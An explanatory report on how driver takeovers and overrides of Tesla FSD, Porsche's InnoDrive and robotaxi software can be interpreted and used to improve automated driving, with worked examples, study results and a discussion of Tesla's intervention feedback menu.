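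Drivers also take over accidentally by moving the steering wheel. Interviewees described switching the system off mid-bend by resting a hand on the wheel or nudging it to satisfy the attention check. These takeovers may be hard to find in the data because small deliberate corrections look much the same. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), based on 98 trips by two Autopilot drivers, linked disengagements to even slight changes in steering and speed.

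### Mandatory and voluntary interventions

A driver makes a *voluntary* intervention when they want different behaviour in a situation the system is meant to handle. An intervention is *mandatory* when the situation requires it because the system can't cope. Schwager also counts corrections of the system's errors as mandatory. Treating all mandatory interventions as failures would be a mistake, and so would discarding all the voluntary ones.

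Many mandatory interventions involve no software fault. With each driver counted equally, 22% of the interventions in Schwager's study were for traffic lights or right of way, which InnoDrive leaves to the driver, so the system was working as designed when it continued towards a red light. FSD is supposed to stop at red lights by itself, so the same brake press in a Tesla would probably indicate a failure, unless the driver braked before the car had a chance to. Whether an intervention counts as a failure depends on what the software was supposed to do, which can change between versions.

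A voluntary intervention can reveal a fault that the driver doesn't recognise as one. InnoDrive sometimes mistakes another vehicle for the one ahead and slows down for it, so the driver presses the accelerator. Schwager's participants worked on driver assistance and could often tell that this had happened. An ordinary owner might say only that the car was too slow, and the developer would then record a sensing error as a driver preference. Likewise, a driver whose car waits too long at a stop sign may feel only impatience, even when the software has misread something.

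The system's design can also be at fault when the system works as intended. Several of Schwager's drivers complained that InnoDrive slowed too early and too strongly for a lower speed limit while the traffic around them flowed on, which made them feel like an obstacle. Pressing the accelerator there is voluntary, but if many drivers do it at the same sign, the developer has good reason to reconsider how the car slows down. This argument has a limit, because InnoDrive keeps to the legal speed and some of the drivers who wanted to go faster wanted to exceed it.

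Repeated interventions by one driver are also more informative than a single voluntary press, which is weak evidence even about the person who made it. Schwager found that individual drivers were usually too inconsistent to justify general changes to the system's driving style. He proposed instead to adjust its speed for a particular driver only at places where that driver intervened consistently.

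Voluntary interventions seem to reflect dissatisfaction. Drivers who made more of them per minute tended to be less satisfied with InnoDrive (rank correlation −0.59). The correlation was weaker for interventions outside the system's design (−0.32) and could easily be due to chance. Schwager suggests that drivers forgive a system for limits they know about. This is plausible, but with 17 drivers, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

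### Taking over before the software can fail

A driver who distrusts the software may switch it off before the difficult part begins. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate in a way he was comfortable with. "Sometimes I'm just not willing to find out," he said. Another is fairly sure the car would stop behind slowing traffic, but brakes himself about 80% of the time because it stops later than he would. Both are supervising the car sensibly, but their takeovers prevent the developer from learning what the software would have done.

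This makes it hard to estimate how often the software fails at such a junction. Suppose that cars approach it $n$ times with the software on, that drivers take over early $t$ times, and that the software visibly fails in $f$ of the remaining approaches. If drivers had always let it continue, the share $p$ of approaches in which it failed would be somewhere in the range

$$\frac{f}{n} \le p \le \frac{f+t}{n}$$

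If drivers take over early on 40 of 100 approaches and the software visibly fails on 3 others, the true failure rate could be anything from 3% to 43%. Counting every early takeover as a failure gives the upper figure. Dropping the early takeovers gives 3 out of 60, or 5%, which is a fair estimate only if drivers take over as often in easy moments as in hard ones, and they probably don't. If they step in mainly when traffic is heavy, the remaining 60 approaches are the easier ones and 5% is too low. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range, because it won't show what the software would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

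Early takeovers may still provide information about the software, depending on why the driver distrusts it. One interviewee always switches Autopilot off before a particular motorway corner and on again after it, because he knows the map is wrong there. His takeover points to a fault, though the recording shows only someone driving round a corner manually. Another interviewee keeps FSD Beta "on a very short leash" in New York City because he has little experience with it there. His takeovers reflect his limited knowledge of the software, which may be capable of driving there.

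Even well-founded distrust can become outdated. If the software does something really bad a few times on a stretch of road, one interviewee stops using it there until the next update, then tries again. Not every driver will be so systematic. If Tesla corrects the map at that motorway corner but the driver keeps switching the software off before it, the disengagements will look like signs of a problem that no longer exists.

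Drivers' habits can also change while the software stays the same. In pilot drives with five people, Schwager saw that those who did not know InnoDrive intervened unnecessarily because they were unsure what it could handle. His main study included only people who already knew the system, and they made fewer voluntary interventions on their first commute than on later ones. Differences in takeovers between new and experienced customers may therefore reflect the customers more than the software.

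### Pressing the wrong pedal

Drivers can also intervene by accident. Schwager's participants reported 78 unintentional interventions, about 2% of the total. Most such mistakes are probably harmless, but pressing the accelerator instead of the brake can be disastrous, and a developer who assumes the press was intentional will conclude that the driver wanted to speed up.

The best data on drivers pressing the wrong pedal come from crashes. In *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021), the American road safety regulator NHTSA examined claims that Teslas had accelerated by themselves. It reviewed 217 crashes and had recorded data or video for 118 of them. It found no fault in the cars that would explain the acceleration, and concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Of the 211 crashes it considered relevant, 86% happened in car parks, driveways and similar places.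 The findings show what this mistake looks like in a log, but not how often drivers make it while software is driving, because NHTSA was not studying takeovers.

In 97% of these crashes for which data was available, the driver pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down, and in 97% the hardest press began less than two seconds before the collision. The driver never braked in 90% of them and braked less than a second before impact in the rest. One driver was turning into her driveway at about 5 mph when the accelerator went from 0 to 88% in roughly a second. She released it 0.9 seconds before the car hit the wall of her house and braked about half a second after that.

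If a driver presses the accelerator while meaning to brake, a program that treats every override as a request for more speed would wrongly classify the press as evidence that the car was moving too slowly. Training on the press as an example of good driving would be worse, since the model would learn to accelerate towards a wall.

A sudden, nearly full press of the accelerator towards an obstacle differs clearly from the light press that gets a car moving at a stop sign, so a developer could filter out the clearest cases of pedal error. Tesla's cars may already be able to detect some of them. Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Exec Says Autopilot Prevents About 40 Crashes Per Day*, reports a claim by Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, that when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake, the cars recognise the error, cut the power and brake. Loveday notes that the figure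 of 40 prevented crashes a day is impossible to confirm. A press that the car has blocked this way should not count as a sign that the driver objected to how the software was driving.

Milder accelerator mistakes will be harder to detect than those in NHTSA's data, which ended in a crash. A driver who notices the mistake after a quarter of a second and lifts their foot leaves only a brief, shallow press in the log. An impatient driver who deliberately presses the accelerator at a stop sign can leave the same trace.

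## How drivers signal poor driving without switching the system off

Most drivers who press the accelerator do so on purpose, and many of them want the software to stay on. A driver at a stop sign might press the pedal lightly to make the car move off sooner, even though they are happy with the steering and don't want to drive the rest of the way by hand. Drivers can also change the set speed or use the turn signal to request a lane change. These overrides may be the only sign of mild dissatisfaction, but the developer still has to work out what the driver disliked.

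### Why drivers correct only part of the driving

An override suits a fault that affects only one control. If the car is too slow, the driver can press the accelerator while the software keeps steering. If it stays behind a lorry for too long, the driver can signal and let the software change lanes. Disengaging would solve these problems too, but the driver would have to take over both steering and speed, perhaps halfway through a junction, and then switch the software back on. The change of control may also make the ride less smooth. These drawbacks may help explain why the Cadillac drivers in Gershon and colleagues' study switched to speed control alone more often than they went straight to manual driving.

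Some drivers also tolerate poor driving without switching the software off, though the evidence here is anecdotal. In *How to give the Mothership good data regarding disengagement?*, the owner who started the thread describes letting the software delay at a light, or turn the wheel oddly at low speed, to see whether it corrects itself. If the behaviour persists, he reports it with the on-screen button. Another user says that his car sometimes slows down on a clear, straight road for no reason he can think of, and that he speeds up with the pedal.

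### Doing nothing, overriding or disengaging

A simple model shows how the driver's choice depends on the fault. Let $s$ be how bad the consequences would be if the driver did nothing, $r_a$ the share of that harm which response $a$ removes, and $c_a$ what the response costs the driver in effort and lost smoothness. The value of the response is then

$$U(a) = r_a\,s - c_a$$

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Doing nothing has a value of zero. The burden on the driver is 0.5 for pressing the accelerator and 3 for disengaging. When the car hesitates at a clear junction, $s$ is 5, pressing the accelerator removes 90% of the problem, and disengaging removes all of it. When the car steers towards a kerb, $s$ is 100, and pressing the accelerator makes the problem 20% worse because the car reaches the kerb faster.

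| Response | Car hesitates ($s = 5$) | Car steers towards a kerb ($s = 100$) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Press the accelerator | 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 = 4 | −0.2 × 100 − 0.5 = −20.5 |
| Disengage | 5 − 3 = 2 | 100 − 3 = 97 |

The driver overrides in the first case and disengages in the second, partly because the faults differ in severity and partly because the accelerator helps with hesitation but not with the steering fault. With these numbers, a driver would press the accelerator for any hesitation with $s$ between about 0.6 and 25, and disengage only above that. For the steering fault, the driver would do nothing until $s$ reaches 3 and then disengage.

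A mild steering fault is therefore less likely to show up in the data than an equally mild speed fault. The forum owner gives the example of a safe but clumsy right turn in which the steering wheel goes 90 degrees to the right, comes back 45 degrees, and then turns right again. In a Tesla, the driver cannot correct the steering by hand without switching the software off, so many drivers will probably not intervene. A developer who compares the number of steering and speed interventions could wrongly conclude that the steering is better.

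The costs can also change while the software drives the same way. Tesla's compulsory menu of reasons may have made disengaging more annoying, though this is an inference and nobody seems to have measured the effect. If the cost of disengaging in the example rose from 3 to 5, the driver would tolerate steering faults until $s$ reached 5 and would keep overriding hesitations up to 45. The developer would see fewer disengagements from the same driving.

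Drivers don't do this calculation while driving, and in sudden danger they probably brake or grab the wheel out of habit. The model also assumes that the driver has noticed the fault and knows what each control does. It is more useful for predicting which faults will go unrecorded than what one person will do.

### What the choice of control reveals

The control that the driver uses gives some indication of the reason. Schwager reports which controls his 17 drivers used for each kind of reason, and from his figures one can work out how often each control went with each reason:

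| Driver's input | Times used | Wanted different behaviour | Situation outside the design | Wrong sensor, sign or map data | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 1,457 | 64% | 15% | 15% | 6% |
| Higher set speed | 796 | 91% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Lower set speed | 113 | 78% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Brake | 915 | 16% | 63% | 13% | 8% |

A higher set speed is the clearest of these signals, partly because drivers had to use the pedals for everything that Porsche's InnoDrive was not designed to handle. Pressing the accelerator is more ambiguous, because drivers also did it to overtake, merge, get InnoDrive going again after a long stop, and cancel braking for a vehicle that wasn't in their way.

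When drivers intervened because they preferred different behaviour, they seldom switched InnoDrive off, so a developer who counted only disengagements would have missed 91% of these interventions.

These drivers seem to have asked for more speed so often because they wanted to go faster, not just because it was easier to ask for. With the pedals, they asked for more speed about six and a half times as often as for less, but the accelerator overrides InnoDrive, while the brake switches it off. Raising the set speed is as easy as lowering it, and drivers who wanted different behaviour still raised it about eight times as often as they lowered it.

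How hard a driver presses the pedal is a poor guide to how much faster they want to go. Schwager noticed that drivers often pressed considerably harder than necessary because they were annoyed. In his view, an intervention reliably shows only where it happened and whether the driver wanted to go faster or slower. Hard presses might still help a developer decide which interventions to look at first, since they may show how strongly the driver objected.

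Knowing whether the driver wanted to go faster or slower is not enough for the developer to decide what to change. If the driver at the stop sign pressed the accelerator because the software was too slow, the software should wait less at clear junctions. If the driver was merely in a hurry, the software should not change. If the driver wanted to go before an approaching car, the developer has to decide whether the gap was big enough, and the pedal signal doesn't show the gap.

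Drivers' comments sometimes make clear why they intervened. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), which covers the same Porsche drives as Schwager's thesis, describes drivers pressing the accelerator in stop-and-go traffic to close up to the vehicle ahead, especially at traffic lights. They often called the system "too sluggish" in these situations.

Pressing the accelerator can also make up for something the software did earlier. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) studied one driver overtaking on a French motorway in a Renault with adaptive cruise control, which controlled the speed while the driver steered. On one trip the driver was not allowed to touch the pedals, on another the system was off, and on a third the driver could press the accelerator whenever the system's response fell short. The driver tended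 to override the system when the car was close behind a slower vehicle and well below the speed limit or the set speed.

Data from Xu and colleagues suggest that an override only partly reflects the acceleration the driver expected, although they treat it as a true record. They sorted 140 overtakes into strong, moderate and nearly flat acceleration. Acceleration was nearly flat in 61 of the 88 overtakes driven by hand, typically because the car approached with speed to spare, but in only 3 of the 52 overrides. The driver may have pressed the accelerator hard during overrides because the system had already slowed the car behind the other vehicle. Software that copied the press would learn to accelerate hard from close behind, when the driver might have preferred not to slow down in the first place. This is only a possibility, because traffic may have differed between the trips.

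Their system uses the car's situation at the start of an overtake and the previous five seconds of driving to predict which kind of acceleration the driver will want. It chose correctly in 89% of test cases, but there were only about 28 test cases. The accelerations it generated started earlier than the cruise control's and had lower peaks than the driver's. Xu and colleagues have begun a simulator study but have not yet reported how drivers react to the system's accelerations.

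### Porsche's self-adjusting speed control

InnoDrive does not store corrections, so a driver who dislikes how it slows down for a village has to correct it on every trip. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a version that stores them. Drivers control both versions the same way, and in both a changed set speed lasts until the next speed limit. After each drive, an algorithm computes a new speed plan for the route.

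The algorithm does not simply replay what the driver did. In one recording from the earlier road study, InnoDrive slowed down for two lower speed limits in a row, and the driver pressed the accelerator four times. The driver explained that they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly. But the first press came just before the car reached the first limit, the second was far too strong, and the car slowed down again after each press. Replaying these inputs would make the ride jerky. It is also unclear whether people want a car to drive as they do. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers preferred a style like their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one.

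To make up for the late reaction, the algorithm stretches each press backwards along the road. It moves a point recorded at position $d_i$ to

$$d_i' = d_i - \alpha\,(d_n - d_i)$$

where $d_n$ is the position at which the press ended and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose the driver pressed the accelerator from 200 m to 260 m along the route. The end stays at 260 m. The start moves back by half the length of the press, or 30 m, to 170 m, and the midpoint moves from 230 m to 215 m. The new plan can then also change the stretch where the driver was already dissatisfied but had not yet reacted.

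The start moves back by at most the distance the car covers in 3 seconds. At a steady speed, this limit affects presses that last longer than 6 seconds. The algorithm also stretches less near sharp bends, where it might otherwise overwrite necessary braking.

The speeds then need an adjustment. Suppose the car was slowing from 74 km/h at 170 m to 70 km/h at 200 m, where the driver pressed the pedal. Moving the start of the press to 170 m would make the speed jump from 74 to 70. The algorithm therefore adds 4 km/h at the start and gradually less after that, down to nothing at the end. If the driver was doing 76 km/h at the midpoint, the adjusted figure is 78. Finally, the algorithm averages the adjusted speeds with InnoDrive's own plan and smooths the result. With these invented speeds, it gives:

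| Position | InnoDrive's plan | Adjusted driver's speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 m | 74 km/h | 74 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 215 m | 68 km/h | 78 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 260 m | 62 km/h | 74 km/h | 68 km/h |

Averaging reduces the effect of overreactions, but it also halves the corrections of drivers who knew exactly what they wanted. If the plan is 10 km/h too slow and the driver demonstrates the right speed on every drive, the shortfall is 5 km/h after one update and 2.5 after two. One participant kept pressing the accelerator before higher speed limits even after the updates, and Schwager thinks the algorithm had been too cautious there. The algorithm adopts changes to the set speed in full, because drivers tend to choose those more deliberately. If the driver changes the set speed within four seconds of entering a new speed limit, the change applies to the whole stretch with that limit.

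Schwager set the factor of 0.5 by judgement rather than by measuring drivers. He chose the algorithm's settings by looking at the speed plans it produced for a set of typical interventions. He had no objective test for the right plan, so he had to rely on whether people liked the result.

Schwager and colleagues tested the adaptive version of InnoDrive against the ordinary one with 43 people in a moving simulator, on a 4.5 km rural road with no other traffic. Each person first used the ordinary version for two drives in which they could intervene and one in which they could not, then filled in a questionnaire. They repeated this with the adaptive version, which started with what it had learned from their second drive. They did not know how the two versions differed, though they had heard that the systems adjusted to them in some way.

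Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5 with the adaptive version. Of the 43 people, 34 scored it higher and 6 scored it lower. When asked about the car's speeds, 40 preferred the adaptive version. The share of driving time under intervention fell from 54.68% to 22.97%.

The fall in intervention time should be interpreted carefully, because the measure counts all the time during which a changed set speed is in force. With the ordinary version, a driver who raised the set speed once could be counted as intervening for a minute. The adaptive version kept the change for the next drive, and the study then stopped counting it. This saved drivers effort, but much of the improvement came from remembering the set speed. Pedal use is a better test of whether the algorithm worked out what drivers wanted, and time spent on the pedals still fell substantially, from 22.32% to 12.04%.

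Everyone used the ordinary version first because the adaptive one had to learn from those drives. Some of the higher satisfaction with the adaptive version may come from people getting used to the simulator and the road. All the participants were Porsche employees who regularly used driver assistance, and they had only two drives to correct the adaptive version. They were still intervening at the end, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped with more practice.

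Drivers also weren't reliably more satisfied when they intervened less. Schwager estimates from the same data that satisfaction would be 0.65 points lower for a driver who always intervenes than for one who never does, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Even if the estimate is correct, fewer interventions would explain only about 0.2 of the 0.58-point rise in satisfaction.

Some participants found the adaptive version confusing. The display might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Twelve participants complained that the system did not communicate enough, and several said this was the main reason they gave the ordinary version a higher overall score even though they liked its speeds less.

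Four participants intervened by accident, for example by pushing the control stalk the wrong way. The system learned from these mistakes too, and the participants found it hard to make it unlearn them. For real roads, Schwager and colleagues recommend sorting interventions by reason and learning only from those that a driver repeats at the same place, but the system they tested did neither. Requiring repetition should filter out most accidental interventions, since few drivers would repeatedly push the stalk the wrong way at the same place.

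### One driver's taste or a change for everyone

A developer who has found a consistent preference must decide whether to apply it to one driver or every driver, and to one place or every place of the same kind. After comparing such options on his road data, Schwager proposed adjusting InnoDrive for one driver at one place. No general change suited all the drivers, and applying one driver's change to every place of the same kind suited only a few drivers, at certain kinds of place. For example, a driver might regularly speed up in two particular bends on the way to work but not intervene in the others.

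This may reflect the size of the study as well as the nature of taste. Seventeen people driving their own commutes can show little about whether hundreds of others would want the same change at the same bend, but a manufacturer with a large fleet could find out. If most drivers press the accelerator at a certain stop sign, the software is probably waiting too long there, and the developer should look for a general correction. The change should be limited to one driver's car if that driver presses it every day and hardly anyone else does.

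For this comparison, the developer has to include the drivers who did not press the accelerator. Suppose 20 of 100 drivers speed the car up by 10 km/h in a bend and the rest are content with its speed. The average increase wanted across all 100 drivers is only 2 km/h, so raising the speed by 10 km/h for everyone would make the car too fast for 80 of them. Even 2 km/h may be too much, because some drivers who did nothing may have wanted to go slower, but not enough to brake and switch the software off.

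Some corrections should apply to everyone even if only one driver makes them. For example, a driver may press the accelerator to cancel braking for a vehicle in another lane. If the car stores that press as a personal preference, it will plan a higher speed at that spot, although the sensing error had nothing to do with the place. The developer also loses evidence of the error if that driver then stops complaining. In Schwager's road study, 15% of accelerator presses corrected wrong sensor, sign or map data, so this mistake would not be rare.

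Personal settings can also make the software harder to evaluate. If a car adapts to its driver and the driver intervenes less, the developer cannot assume that other drivers will also intervene less. It would make sense to measure changes to the shared software with personal adjustments switched off, or at least to count the two kinds of improvement separately.

### When drivers want to speed

Drivers who ask for more speed sometimes want the car to exceed the legal limit. InnoDrive does not speed up for a higher limit until it has passed the sign. Eleven participants in the simulator study criticised how rigidly the ordinary version kept to the limits and how abruptly it changed speed at the signs. The adaptive version learned to drive as they preferred, even when that meant exceeding the limit.

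A request that sounds harmless, such as the one for later and smoother braking, can make the car pass a speed limit sign too fast, because a car that starts braking later must brake harder to reach the same speed by the sign. In the worked example, suppose a 60 km/h limit begins at 275 m, where InnoDrive had planned to be at 60 km/h and the driver was still doing 70 km/h. The averaged plan passes the sign at 65 km/h.

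Drivers are responsible for speeding with their own foot on the pedal, but responsibility is less clear if the car speeds by itself on the next trip. The driver may not realise the car has learned to speed, particularly if the display still shows the legal limit. Tesla's version 15 raises a similar question when it learns to stop slowing for a speed camera. Schwager leaves the issue to those who would turn his prototype into a product, noting that it would have to comply with the law.

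A developer could respect part of the preference without teaching the car to speed. In the example, the car could keep to the new plan until 215 m, where it is doing 73 km/h, and then brake to 60 km/h by the sign. It would slow at about 1.1 m/s² over the last 60 metres, compared with about 0.7 m/s² under the original plan. The driver would get the later braking but not the smoother ride. Someone who still wanted to pass the sign at 70 km/h could press the accelerator each time, and the car would not store the press.

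Letting such presses influence the software that everyone uses is riskier. If enough customers speed on a road, training on their shared preference would make speeding the default for people who never asked for it. Even when drivers agree on a speed, the developer still has to check whether it is legal and safe.

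## Telling software failures from other takeovers

Before training on a takeover, a developer has to decide whether the software was driving badly. Pedal and steering data are rarely enough to tell, but the developer can ask the driver, have people watch the video, simulate what the software would have done without the takeover, or train a program to sort the cases. Tesla has asked its customers, at first with an optional voice message and later with a menu they could not close.

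### Asking the driver

In 2023, Tesla added voice notes to version 11.3 of FSD Beta. In release notes quoted by Teslarati, Tesla invited drivers to send "an anonymous voice message describing your experience" after an intervention. According to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11*, the car displayed a card, and the driver could press a button on the steering wheel and spend about ten seconds describing what had happened. If the driver ignored the card, it disappeared after a few seconds. Drivers can use voice notes to report problems that nobody at Tesla had thought of, but Tesla only gets them from drivers who are willing to talk.

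In late April 2026, Tesla made an answer compulsory. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reported that a new menu stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a note. Tesla then kept changing it, as Electrek, Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026), Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) and Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported:

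| Date in 2026 | FSD version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | 14.3.2 | An answer becomes compulsory; the options are Preference, Comfort (later Discomfort), Critical and Other |
| A few days later | 14.3.2 | Navigation replaces Other |
| About 1 May | 14.3.2 | A smaller menu no longer blocks other controls on the screen |
| May | 14.3.3 | Tesla adds new options |
| By 20 June | Not stated | The options are Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other; Tesla closes the shortcut for dismissing the menu |
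| November | 15 | Tesla removes the menu |

Drivers could dismiss the menu by pressing the microphone button twice, which sent Tesla an empty voice note. After Tesla removed this shortcut, drivers had to wait at least three seconds before stopping a recording, so the quickest way to dismiss the menu was to tap any option. This probably made the data worse, because a random tap looks like a real answer, while an empty note at least showed Tesla that the driver had given no reason.

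Several drivers told Electrek's writer that they tapped a random option because none of the categories fitted. TeslaMagz's *Tesla revises takeover reporting in Full Self-Driving v14.3.2* reported that many owners chose "Preference" when nothing was wrong. Teslarati reported that many were annoyed enough to answer "Critical" every time. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have published how common each habit was.

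Even a modest number of careless answers can make most reports in a rare category wrong. Suppose that drivers take over 2,000 times, that 100 of these takeovers are critical, and that drivers answer honestly 80% of the time. If they tap one of the four options at random the rest of the time, Tesla receives 180 "Critical" reports, of which 85 are correct. If the careless answers are all "Critical" instead, Tesla receives 480 such reports, of which only 100 are correct.

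The menu changes also make answers hard to compare over time. By June, drivers could no longer choose "Preference" or "Comfort", so someone who disliked a jerky turn and someone who just felt like driving would both have had to pick "Other", unless they recorded a note. A rise in "Other" between May and June would therefore not be evidence about the software.

Some drivers also objected to the timing. Electrek and Ro (2026), in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD*, both describe the menu as a distraction for a driver who has just taken over and may still be dealing with an emergency. Neither quotes a reply from Tesla. In release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, Tesla only asks drivers to help improve the software by selecting a reason. According to Teslarati, it is unclear whether Tesla removed the menu because of the complaints or because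 it no longer needed the answers.

The answers may still have been useful for deciding what to build. Infobae reports that Elon Musk named parking problems as the most common reason for taking over and announced that FSD would learn where and how drivers park at places they often visit. Drivers can easily report a missing feature like this, but they are less able to explain an error inside the software. For example, a driver can report that the car nearly hit a cyclist, but not whether the software failed to detect the cyclist or detected them and planned badly. The menu also appears only after takeovers, so a driver who just presses the accelerator at a stop sign probably never sees it.

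### Having people watch the recordings

A reviewer can look for causes that the driver didn't notice or report. At the University of Tartu's Autonomous Driving Lab, people examined images and video of each disengagement of the lab's test car and entered the reason in a spreadsheet (Hein, 2025, *Automating the Classification of Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks*).

The lab divides disengagements into planned and unplanned ones. The five planned classes cover things the car cannot or is not allowed to do by itself, such as driving backwards or going faster than 50 km/h. The four unplanned classes are: an obstacle blocks the car, the car loses track of its position, the driver feels unsafe, or the driver switches the software back on and the earlier problem is still there. The last class is useful because it keeps the developer from counting one fault twice. The "feels unsafe"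 class is less informative because it records the driver's judgement but not what the software did wrong.

Planned disengagements seem to be easier to sort automatically. In 2024, a student at the lab, Pirjo Jõelo, built a tool that used fixed rules to separate planned from unplanned disengagements and sort the planned ones into their five classes. It still required manual inspection, and it did not sort the unplanned ones, which are more likely to involve faults. Hein then trained eight neural networks, each to recognise one class, and left uncertain cases unlabelled. All the test drives followed the same route over about three weeks, so a network could do well on them by learning where each kind of disengagement usually happens, which would not help on other roads.

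Manual review is expensive, so a developer with a large fleet can review only a sample of takeovers. Electrek puts the number of active FSD subscribers at nearly half a million. If each took over once a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each case, Tesla would need more than 1,000 people watching video for eight hours a day.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In Wang and Zhou's study, a second reviewer disagreed with the first label on about a fifth of the clips. Reviewers who know that the driver took over may also be inclined to see a fault. A developer could measure this by mixing in clips of ordinary driving, edited to look like the takeover clips, and counting how often reviewers find faults in them.

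### Replaying the scene without the takeover

The developer can also estimate what the software would have done next by rebuilding the scene in a simulator, leaving the software in control and checking whether the car crashes, gets stuck or drives on normally. The robotaxi company Waymo has done this, and Schwall and colleagues described the simulated outcomes in 2020.

Replay is particularly useful when drivers take over before the software has had a chance to fail. In the earlier junction example, where the failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, the developer could narrow the range by simulating what would have happened without the 40 early takeovers, as long as the simulation is realistic.

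If a person takes over at a stop sign with no other traffic, it should be easy to simulate whether the software would have waited one more second or ten. In traffic, the result depends on what other road users do, and the recording only shows how they behaved after the person took over.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, describe two common ways to simulate other road users. The simpler one replays their recorded movements, so they can't react if the software acts differently from the driver. Suppose the driver took over and kept a steady speed, but the software would have braked at 3 m/s². In the simulation, a car following 15 metres behind at the same speed would hit the braking car after about 3.2 seconds. On the road, the following driver would probably have braked too, so the simulated crash is not good evidence of a software fault.

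The mistake can also make the software look better than it is. If an oncoming car slowed down in the recording because the human driver edged out of the junction, it will slow down in the simulation whatever the software does, so a reckless turn could look safe.

The other approach is to give simulated road users rules for reacting, such as a formula that keeps each car at a sensible distance from the one ahead. They may then not repeat the behavior that led to the takeover. For example, a vehicle that cut in abruptly on the road may stay in its lane in the simulation, so the developer does not learn how the software would have handled the cut-in.

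A replay without a crash doesn't prove that the software drove well. The car may have braked late enough to frighten its occupants, or turned into the wrong street. The developer has to check for such errors separately. Drivers may also take over out of embarrassment, which there is no obvious way to simulate.

### Looking for unusual traffic

DRARL, a method from Zhou and colleagues, sorts takeovers automatically by examining the surrounding traffic. It is meant for driving software trained by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. Such software often fails in situations unlike those it trained on, so DRARL looks for road users whose behaviour was rare in training and treats that behaviour as the reason for the takeover.

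For each road user in the recording, a prediction network that has learned from the software's training history generates 1,000 positions where that road user might be one second later. The program then estimates how probable the real position was. If the probability is below 0.01%, it counts the behaviour as unusual. The reason begins at

$$b = \min\{t \le d : e(t) < 0.0001\}$$

where $e(t)$ is the estimated probability of what the road user did next and $d$ is the moment of disengagement. In one case, the network expected a pedestrian to give way, but the pedestrian sped up, so the program placed $b$ at the moment the acceleration began. If no road user did anything unusual, the program classifies the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training.

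Zhou and colleagues designed their program to find only takeovers caused by the abnormal behaviour of other road users, so a developer who used it as a general filter would lose many software faults. The program would discard a takeover at an empty stop sign, however long the car had been waiting, because nobody else was there to behave abnormally. It would also discard takeovers for jerky steering or a wrong turn in ordinary traffic.

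The program can also keep takeovers that it should discard. For example, a driver might take over to stop for coffee while the software is handling a cyclist's odd behavior well.

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt typical cases in a simulator. They report that the program correctly identified 92.5% of casual disengagements, but they calculated this figure from 2,400 frames of normal driving in which nobody took over. They treated each frame as a casual takeover and counted it as correctly identified if the program found nothing unusual, which happened in 2,221 frames.

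Real casual takeovers could be harder to identify. Nervous drivers probably take over more often when the traffic looks a little strange, which is also when the program is most likely to find something unusual. If the 92.5% applies to single frames, the error rate also rises with the length of the recording. For a five-second recording with ten frames and independent errors, the program would wrongly find a reason in 54% of casual takeovers, because $1 - 0.925^{10} \approx 0.54$. Errors in neighbouring frames are probably related, so the real figure should be lower, but it could still be well above 7.5%.

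When Zhou and colleagues ignored everything more than 20 metres from the car, the identification rate rose to 99.7%. This would help in slow city traffic, but at 50 km/h a car covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, and drivers often react to things further away.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the program on disengagements that had nothing to do with planning. They put rubbish that the driving software did not perceive in the simulated car's path. A second piece of software, which could detect the rubbish, stopped the car in place of a human driver. The program was supposed to find nothing unusual in the traffic and rule out the planner as the cause. It did so in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%).

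That makes sense if separate teams work on perception and planning. But the developer of an end-to-end model, which handles both, would want to keep these cases, since the car was about to hit something it should have avoided. Zhou and colleagues also show examples in which the program found the right road user, but they do not report how often it recognises real planning failures.

### What the DRARL training results show

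Once the program finds a reason, DRARL uses it to train the driving software in simulation. Zhou and colleagues tried this with two kinds of danger: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and a vehicle cutting in after overtaking. They rebuilt 100 cases of each and trained on about 5% of them.

In some training runs, the pedestrian repeats the recorded dash and then starts reacting to the car. In others, the pedestrian reacts to the car from the moment the dash would have begun, and usually does not dash. The software therefore has to handle the dash without learning to stop for every pedestrian near the road.

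They compared DRARL with two other methods. Direct replay trained the software on the recordings without looking for a reason. The random-start method was the same as DRARL except that it picked the start of the reason at random. A test counted as passed if the car neither crashed nor got stuck:

| Training method | Person rushing across: passed / crashed / stuck | Vehicle cutting in: passed / crashed / stuck |
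|---|---|---|
| Direct replay | 55% / 45% / 0% | 58% / 42% / 0% |
| Random start | 49% / 12% / 39% | 50% / 35% / 15% |
| DRARL | 82% / 0% / 18% | 81% / 6% / 13% |

(The "stuck" figures for direct replay and DRARL are the remainder after subtracting the other two.) DRARL also earned the highest average reward in both scenarios, 0.67 and 0.61, compared with −0.18 and −0.21 for direct replay and 0.05 and −0.32 for the random start.

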